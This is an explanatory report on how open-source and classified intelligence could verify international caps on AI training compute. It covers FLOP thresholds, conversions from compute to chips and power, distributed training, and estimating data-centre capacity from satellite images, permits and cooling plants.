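# Combining open-source and classified intelligence to verify limits on AI training

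## What a training limit is and what checking it involves

A limit on AI training is a rule that caps the computing power a developer may use to train one AI model. States that agreed to such a rule would want to know whether the others were complying, including at unreported sites. They could look at public evidence, such as satellite images, energy records and chip sales, and at what their intelligence services collect in secret. How much each source would help depends on what the rule forbids and which part of the checking it is used for.

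### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with pre-training on a broad range of data, then do post-training, which shapes the model for particular tasks. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Inference doesn't change the parameters, so it falls outside a training limit, though it mostly runs on the same kinds of chips.

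FLOP is short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, includes "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the size of one of 10^24.

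Chips can also calculate faster by using shorter, less exact numbers, so a treaty has to specify how to count those operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, has published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft counts either the operations actually done or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is larger, so a developer could not shrink the total by switching format.

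### Why the limits count computing power

Governments worry about what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit these capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they use computing power as a stand-in.

Limiting computing power has five practical advantages for anyone who has to check compliance, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Advanced models need a great deal of computing power, and the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware fills buildings, so outsiders can notice it. Chips can't be copied over a network, as data and algorithms can. Operations can be counted. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90 percent. The alternatives look harder to check. *Verifying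 International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that electricity has too many other uses to account for, while stored data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

Training compute is only a loose stand-in for capability, and it gets looser over time. Scher and colleagues estimate from historical data that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^24 in about two years, which could put it below a fixed limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. The historical rate may well be too low for 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that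 summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

Proposals differ on what to do about this. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself and let a technical body lower the thresholds, hoping to maintain the limits for decades if necessary. Baker and colleagues at RAND think that preventing violations indefinitely is probably unviable, so a FLOP ceiling would work only for a limited time. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest capabilities while societies prepare defences.

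### The thresholds on paper

The relevant numbers come from MIRI's draft, which no government has adopted, and from EU law, which is in force. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the legal text, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the Commission applies it.

| Level (FLOP) | Where it stands | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Report before starting; inspectors must approve |
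| 10^23, post-training | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Ban |
| 10^23 | Non-binding EU guideline (European Commission) | Model normally counts as general-purpose; documentation and copyright duties |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU law (AI Act Service Desk) | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification and safety duties |

A company may legally cross the European line, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from its training compute. If that fails, it must evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems, and fines have been possible since August 2026. The system starts from what companies report, and its duties apply to those that place a model on the EU market, so it would not cover a secret government project that sold nothing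 in Europe.

The draft treaty targets such projects and is far stricter. Its ceiling is lower than the compute developers had already used. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Because many of those models have public parameters, the draft does not try to stop people from using them. It treats any further training of an old model as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe all these figures as best guesses.

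A second rule supports the ceiling by requiring that any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to do 10^22 FLOP and about two years to do 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

The draft exists in more than one version, and the versions differ on who receives information about declared runs. In the text by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body passes this information to the United States and China to support their own checks. In *Article IV*, published with the same thresholds on the If Anyone Builds It book website, the agency keeps the information to itself unless it finds a violation. An intelligence service would then have much less to compare its own findings with.

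### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means gathering evidence, such as satellite photographs of a new building with a large cooling plant or an inspector's count of chips. Verification means judging from all the evidence whether a party is complying. Enforcement is what other states do about a violation, from diplomatic pressure and sanctions to sabotage. The terms overlap in everyday use. For example, MIRI's draft calls its 10^22 level the "Monitored Threshold", although the process above that level includes approval by inspectors.

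Nuclear agreements divide the work similarly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges whether states comply, and mostly leaves the response to governments, through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues also separate judging compliance from deciding the response. They expect many findings to be ambiguous, and suggest a series of escalating responses to those: ask for clarification, investigate a narrow point, demand more intrusive checks, demand that a cluster pause, and impose a partial penalty. A verifier therefore rarely faces a single yes-or-no decision, and limited evidence can be enough to justify a milder response, such as asking for clarification.

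### Four things to check

Suppose a state declares one data centre and one training run there of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft ceiling. Baker and colleagues break the job of checking such a declaration into four tasks, which here come down to four questions:

- Did the declared run happen as described? The operator may have used 3 × 10^24 FLOP and reported less. Verifiers could rerun samples of the work on chips they trust.
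- Does the run, honestly described, obey the rule? For a bare FLOP ceiling this is close to comparing two numbers. MIRI's draft also allows only approved training techniques, so someone has to read the code.
- Did the declared data centre do anything else? An operator can say that chips are only serving customers, and as MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods notes, most chips that run AI can also train it.
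- Are there clusters that the state has not declared at all, either as separate sites or in a hidden part of a known data centre?

A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap in verification, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the verifier's chance of catching it at the task it does worst. But Baker and colleagues point out that a state could also combine a little unreported computing from declared sites with a little from hidden ones, keeping each amount too small to be noticed.

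Their framework also assumes a certain scale, with thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at half their rated speed would do nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than seven times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Optimism about catching violations of that size does not necessarily apply to a limit of 10^24, let alone 10^22.

Outside intelligence matters most in the search for undeclared clusters. Once a state declares a site, inspectors can enter it and attach measuring devices to its chips and cables, but they can't do this at a site they don't know about. A register that tracks each chip from the factory could also help find undeclared clusters, since it would show when chips went missing. But the register would be weakest for chips sold before it began, and Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, police and mandatory reporting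 to find those. In 2025 they thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments came to understand what was at stake.

Baker and colleagues are more sceptical of public evidence. They class satellite images and open sources as supplements, because a determined state can evade them by building underground or underwater, or by spreading the work over many small sites. Such evasion is difficult and risky, since few firms know how to build an underwater data centre and each one hired could leak the project. They rank national intelligence work higher, as one of six methods that could in principle serve all four tasks, and it does not need the other side's cooperation. However, they call its effectiveness unclear. Their ratings come from an unclassified study based on published literature and 18 expert interviews, so they are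 informed judgements about secret collection, not measurements of it. The IAEA provides a precedent in favour of national intelligence, having often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

### The kinds of intelligence

Intelligence services sort their work by how they obtain information. Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can lawfully get, such as company filings, planning records, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Imagery intelligence comes from visible-light, infrared or radar images taken by satellites or aircraft. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic transmissions. Human intelligence comes from people with access, whether recruited agents, defectors or talkative insiders. Measurement and signature intelligence comes from measuring physical emissions, such as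 heat, vibration or stray radio waves.

Some kinds of evidence on this list can be either open-source or classified, depending on where they came from. A picture of a data centre is open-source intelligence if a company sells it and classified if a military satellite took it, even if both pictures show the same thing. MIRI's draft defines "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own monitoring systems, to include satellite, aerial, signals and cyber collection, but not human sources.

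### The position in December 2026

No treaty limiting training compute is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for the treaty they proposed. Since then, the idea of slowing AI down has spread from think tanks to heads of companies and governments, mostly in forms other than a cap on training compute.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments that takes the difficulty of verification seriously. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI said it would let in independent evaluators too. But President Trump refused a slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal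 a "Cold War playbook". Governments had made slightly more progress by the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord that recommended outside evaluators across the industry.

The same essay calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and instead proposes "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. These are waiting periods before a company may use a new model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports a 14-day wait at Anthropic and a proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait probably leaves little for a satellite to detect, and people inside the company would do most of the checking.

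The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, with disclosure of risks and independent checks.

The proposal closest to arms control is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the core of the plan as a deal to regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither country has to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead.

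## How a compute limit translates into chips, power and time

People outside a data centre can at best see the building, its power supply or a delivery of chips, and cannot count the FLOP done inside. To compare that evidence with a training limit, an analyst has to work out how many chips a run of a given size needs, how much power they draw and how long the run takes.

### The formula

Four numbers determine the size of a training run:

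training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives companies this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Companies can take the numbers from their own records. Outsiders have to find them in other ways:

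- The number of chips can come from sales data or from a site's power supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how rough the second route is. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, still arrived at a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents (H100e), meaning chips with the combined computing power of that many H100s.
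- The peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. It depends on the number format: the H100's 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, and with 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast.
- The share of peak achieved, or utilisation, is always below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, gives 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models. Only the operator can measure it, so outsiders assume a value.
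- The duration is usually two to four months for the most advanced models. Outsiders may notice when a site starts up, but not when a particular run begins or ends.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers a check on the formula. Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data, by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The multiplier is six because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Joint Research Centre uses this method to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama. Meta's 16,384 H100s would need 67 days to perform that many operations at 40 percent utilisation, which is well within the usual range. The two methods typically agree within a factor of two, but the second is little help with a secret model, because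 outsiders don't know how many parameters it has or how much data it was trained on.

### From FLOP to megawatts

An H100 running at 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the training run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chips needed. The table uses 1.3 kW for each H100, including its share of the power for the rest of the server.

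The last row repeats one calculation for Rubin, a chip that Nvidia brought into full production in 2026. Nvidia lists a 16-bit speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and puts 40,000 chips in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip.

| Training run over 90 days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, H100 | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP, H100 | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP, H100 | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP, H100 | 320,000 | 420 MW |
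| 10^26 FLOP, Rubin | 8,000 | 20 MW |

The H100 power figures are probably somewhat low. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts an eight-chip H100 server at 10,200 watts, or 1.275 kW per chip, and adds 10 percent for cooling and other building needs. Epoch AI also adds about 14 percent for networking and other computer equipment. With both additions, each chip accounts for 1.6 kW, and a 10^26 run needs about 51 MW instead of 42.

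### What changes the footprint

Ninety days and 40 percent are only typical values. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the 10^26 run on H100s, except in the last row, which changes both the chip and the number format.

| Change to the 10^26 run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| A year instead of 90 days | 7,900 | 10 MW |
| 20 percent utilisation | 64,000 | 84 MW |
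| 60 percent utilisation | 21,000 | 28 MW |
| 8-bit numbers | 16,000 | 21 MW |
| Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers | 1,800 | 5 MW |

A longer run needs fewer chips, but it gives other states more time to detect it, and training methods improve in the meantime. The Joint Research Centre reports a view that runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year.

Shorter number formats reduce the hardware a training run needs without reducing its official size, since the European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of format. They also account for most of the efficiency gain from newer chips. Rubin does about twice as much 16-bit computing per watt as the H100, but between four and five times as much 8-bit computing. Berg and Ho assume that energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, which would halve the power needed to reach any fixed FLOP limit in a given time about every two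 years.

Because these savings multiply, a year-long 10^26 run in 8-bit format at 60 percent utilisation would need only about 300 Rubin chips and less than 1 MW. Few developers would want to wait that long, so this is better read as a lower bound than as a likely case.

### Which limits leave a visible trace

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would need a substantial industrial site, even on Rubin chips. On H100s, it would need more power than either of two prominent AI data centres listed in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI's Colossus (350 MW) and OpenAI's Abilene site (240 MW). On Rubin chips, it would need about 200 MW in 16-bit format or 46 MW in 8-bit.

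A 10^26 run is a borderline case. A run drawing 42 MW would fill a sizeable data centre, while one drawing 5 MW could fit into part of one. Outsiders might well see the building but have no reason to single it out.

Runs of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, are too small for this kind of search. A single rack of 72 Rubin chips draws about 180 kW and can't be detected in an image of a building. In 90 days it could do 9 × 10^23 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, just under the draft ceiling, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, four times the ceiling.

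The size of the trace depends on the size of the run, not on where the limit lies. A state that broke a 10^24 FLOP ceiling with a 10^27 FLOP run would be as conspicuous as anyone else training at that scale. But dangerous models may not need runs that large. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A covert project aiming at that level could therefore stay in the borderline range or below it. It would probably also need chips for experiments before the main run. The tables leave these out, so the project's real footprint would be larger than they suggest.

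### Why a large site does not prove a large run

Even a 400 MW site full of AI chips may not be training anything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the same infrastructure can train models or deploy them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power had less than half of the total in operation. Smaller developers, cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts probably use much of the rest. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total, and outside estimates from mid-2025 attributed about half of Meta's share to recommenders.

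A site's use can also change without new construction. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. By the arithmetic above, that site could do nearly 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Under the contract, a different company now uses it, perhaps for different tasks.

A developer must divide its chips among the final training run, experiments and paying users. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy less than 2 percent of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer must count the computing that generates private artificial training data towards a model's total, but may leave out safety tests and exploratory research. Two sites could therefore do the same number of operations, with one over a limit and the other far below it.

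Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and software scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, the same activity as answering users. In INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

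Hardware gives only an upper limit on training. Suppose analysts know that a building holds exactly 10,000 H100s. Over 90 days, these could do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 percent of their 16-bit speed, or 9.3 × 10^25 at 60 percent of their 8-bit speed. If the chips only run models for customers, they do no training.

Measurements at the site could narrow this down. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the site's power use follows a repeating rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. With at least two power readings per second, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had declared as inference, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent cases. That result assumes the operator takes no countermeasures. Against the most effective countermeasure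 in the study, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs when given a full day of readings. A satellite can't take two power readings a second, so the method needs a meter at the site, which means monitors must already know the site exists.

### Training spread over several sites

A training run can be split across several sites, although the tables assume it happens in one building. In the simplest arrangement, each site keeps a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. The sites then exchange and combine their proposed adjustments, so all the copies stay the same.

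Large companies already split training runs between sites on a modest scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI studied a much larger version, a 10 GW run across 23 American sites linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable. It estimated that the run would take at most about 5 percent longer than at one site, and that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of construction. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because these are simpler to run. Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 MW, so monitors could find them all, but they would misjudge the size of the run if they treated the sites as separate projects.

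Newer training methods need much less communication between sites. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers developed, each site trains alone for up to several hundred steps before exchanging data with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares a later version with ordinary training for a 5-billion-parameter model in two data centres. To keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, the ordinary method needed a connection of 183 gigabits per second in one test, and the new one needed 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the model did as well on standard tests as one trained at a single site. Those models are small by current standards, but if the results hold for larger ones,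 monitors can't rely on an unusual cable to show which sites are training a model together.

Other projects pool chips that belong to separate participants. The largest known pre-training run of this kind produced Covenant 72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. About 20 participants trained it over the internet, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and no participant needed more than a single server.

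Epoch AI doubts that such networks will catch up with leading developers this decade. At the end of 2025, their largest runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs anywhere, although they had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leaders. Spreading training across sites also makes it less efficient. In one set of DiLoCo experiments, going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. But Epoch AI sees the main obstacle as getting enough volunteers and small firms to contribute chips. A government that already owned the chips wouldn't have that problem, so the forecast is weak evidence about a covert state project.

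Splitting a training run across several sites makes each site harder to find in a search for one large building. If ten equal sites shared a 10^26 run, each would draw about 4 MW, as much as a 10^25 run at one site, and would be as hard to find. There would also be more sites to find. If monitors had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing each site, they would have about a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one. But that site would look like many other small data centres, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that a regulator may be unable to prove that such a site belongs to a larger run.

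Dispersal doesn't reduce the total number of chips, and may increase it. This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to relying on detection of secret data centres. They think several clusters of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size threshold for monitoring clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. MIRI's draft already sets that threshold very low, at 16 H100s. By Epoch AI's conversion, which compares 8-bit speeds, two Rubin chips exceed it.

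## Finding and measuring data centres from images and energy records

Anyone studying a data centre from outside has to find the site, estimate how much power it can use, and work out which chips it runs. Public researchers have become fairly good at estimating power. They are worse at identifying the chips, and nobody knows how often they would find a site whose owner wanted to hide it.

### Finding a site

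Searches for data centres rarely start from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group builds its open database of large AI data centres, lists company announcements, news stories, social media and commercial databases as the usual leads. For example, the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch AI read that some of them were in Madison County. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found a group of large buildings, which they recognised because Amazon had built the same design in Indiana.

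In the United States, local records can then supply an address and a good deal more:

- Air permits: Backup generators burn diesel, so a builder normally needs a permit, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. Gas turbines need one too. The file often includes blueprints and the owner's name.
- Land and tax records: Land-use maps show which plots belong to a project, and a tax agreement gave details of the Goodnight data centre in Texas.
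- Grid connections: The grid operator MISO reported its new large customers in 2024, and many were data centres.

Documents about a data centre may not match what is built, because plans change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares documents with images of two sites. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

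The Ajman images also show fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, but the analyst found them later in an archive, knowing exactly where to look. According to the same study, images alone probably cannot locate even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings look generic. A large flat-roofed hall is probably a warehouse if there are trucks around its edges.

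Rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together usually identify a data centre. Substations are harder to spot in China and the Gulf, where they are often indoors. Cooling is the best clue. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of AI chips uses over 100 kW in about half a square metre of floor, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary rack, and the equipment that removes so much heat has to be outdoors. Epoch AI concludes that such a project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. This is persuasive for a gigawatt site that uses standard cooling, but Epoch AI also notes that a data centre could discharge its hot water into a river, which American law regulates to protect wildlife. A secret project in another country could ignore that law and would then need far fewer visible fans.

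The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection, which could be used to search a whole country for data centres, as "primarily conceptual at present". Researchers have automated part of the work in two studies, but both start with data centres that somebody has already recorded. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trains a model on public records to score how likely a data centre is to be built for AI. Few sites disclose whether they are built for AI, so the model has to treat the rest as unknown rather than as ordinary data centres, and its scores only suggest where to look more closely. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) takes addresses from commercial lists, places them on a map, and has people check each building in aerial photographs.

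Open-source researchers have found secret construction in China without such a list, discovering 320 new missile silos there in 2021 (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). But silos are distinctive, and so easier to identify than data halls, which look like warehouses. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over Inner Mongolia, where several large Chinese data centres stand, would cost at least around $18 million. A research group probably could not afford that, but a government could, and it has military satellites as well.

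### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant shows how much power the building can use. Epoch AI's method has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers look like containers with many small fans on top.
2. Count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. This takes images in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less.
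3. Convert these measurements into cooling capacity, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Divide by an overhead, because the plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT power, the amount the computers can draw.
5. Multiply IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility.

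The first three steps work well for Google's data centre in Omaha. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Manufacturers' specifications imply that a site's true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, and an image can't show fan speed. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and in others they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference figures, which partly explains the close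 fit. It also calculates that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, and this seems a better guide to an unfamiliar site than the two near-exact results.

Mistakes in the first step can be worse. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. It caught the error because that figure was impossible for a building of that size. A mistake that doubled a 40 MW estimate might have gone unnoticed. Standard Amazon buildings are also hard to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, though Epoch AI expects their design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

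Comparing different kinds of evidence helps to catch errors in power estimates. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates based on cooling, chips and reported power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. At Colossus, the local utility had labelled one substation as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst inferred the same capacity for another of similar size, and the utility's own announcement confirmed this. For Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, where American-style permits aren't available, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports an estimate of 286 MW based on cooling, compared with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. Horinger is the most relevant of these examples for a treaty because an outsider could make all three estimates without Huawei's help.

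### From megawatts to chips

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about a site's power use or the type and number of its chips. Epoch AI's results weaken their argument about power use, but it still holds for chips because the roof hides them.

Epoch AI therefore guesses which chips a site uses from its owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company has been buying and assumes that they go into use about three months after sale. A Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, for instance, probably holds Nvidia B200s. Epoch AI then divides the site's IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of servers and networking, to get the number of chips. It multiplies that number by the chip's 8-bit speed relative to an H100 to get the total in H100e. Sometimes a company discloses its chips, so Epoch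 AI doesn't need to guess.

Estimates of a data centre's computing power depend heavily on which chips the analyst assumes it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in August 2026, using Huawei's Ascend chips. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,140 at Meta's data centre in New Albany, Ohio, which Epoch AI believes uses Nvidia B300s. An analyst who assumed B300s at Horinger would estimate 193,000 H100e, 2.4 times too high. The opposite mistake would worry a treaty monitor more. If a Chinese data centre were full of smuggled Nvidia chips, it would have 2.4 times the computing power that an analyst who assumed Ascends would estimate from its cooling plant.

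Racks may also be empty, so for the later buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the stated capacity by 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy in the area. Knowing who owns a data centre does not always reveal who uses its machines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, about xAI's second Memphis site, lists SpaceXAI as the owner and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users. In most such deals, the companies keep secret how they divide the computing capacity.

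### New Albany from image to H100e

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany is a mix of ordinary data centres, rented buildings and weatherproof tents. Parts of it run on two purpose-built 200 MW gas plants, which Williams is building under a ten-year contract, according to Cleanview, an energy project tracker. The site has no single standard cooling system, so Epoch AI combines evidence from cooling equipment with land-use maps, turbine filings and drone video. The table follows the estimate in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*.

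| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Building 1 has little construction around it and cars in the main car park | 76 MW | 87,000 |
| 18 January 2026 | Buildings 2 to 6 have their equipment in place and paved ground | 368 MW | 419,000 |
| 18 May 2026 | Five tents look complete, but work continues around them | 368 MW | 419,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | Infrared video shows hot roof vents on four tents | 471 MW | 536,000 |
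| 30 November 2026 | Projection from the schedules of the gas plants | 676 MW | 770,000 |

Between October and January the estimate rose almost fivefold, mainly because Epoch AI judged that four more buildings had started operating. It based this judgement on paving and the absence of construction machinery. Getting it wrong would have caused a much larger error than miscounting a fan.

The August evidence is stronger. In the infrared video, the roof vents were bright on four of the six neighbouring tents and dark on the other two, so about two-thirds of the group was running. This is consistent with the adjoining power plant, where turbines with 69 percent of the plant's capacity were running. Epoch AI added 103 MW of IT power for the four tents, or about 26 MW each.

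Dividing and multiplying the August total of 471 MW by the usual factor of 1.4 gives a range of 336 to 659 MW, or roughly 380,000 to 750,000 H100e if the chips are B300s. If the site had only older H100s, which each need about 1.45 kW including servers and networking, 471 MW would run about 320,000 of them and 336 MW about 230,000. Having only H100s and power at the bottom of the range is unlikely in buildings that opened in 2026, but the example shows that a wrong guess about chips can matter as much as a wrong estimate of power.

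For some purposes, this uncertainty doesn't matter. If Meta used the whole site for one training run, at 40 percent of the chips' 8-bit speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Across the full range of error, it would take between two days and a little over six. Any site of this size could break any limit under discussion, so monitors would want inspectors there whatever its exact computing capacity.

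Checking a declaration is much harder. Suppose that Meta declared 536,000 H100e at one large site but had installed 750,000. The difference would fall within the image-based estimate's margin of error, yet the extra chips could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, enough for a hidden training run more than ten times the size of a 10^26 FLOP run.

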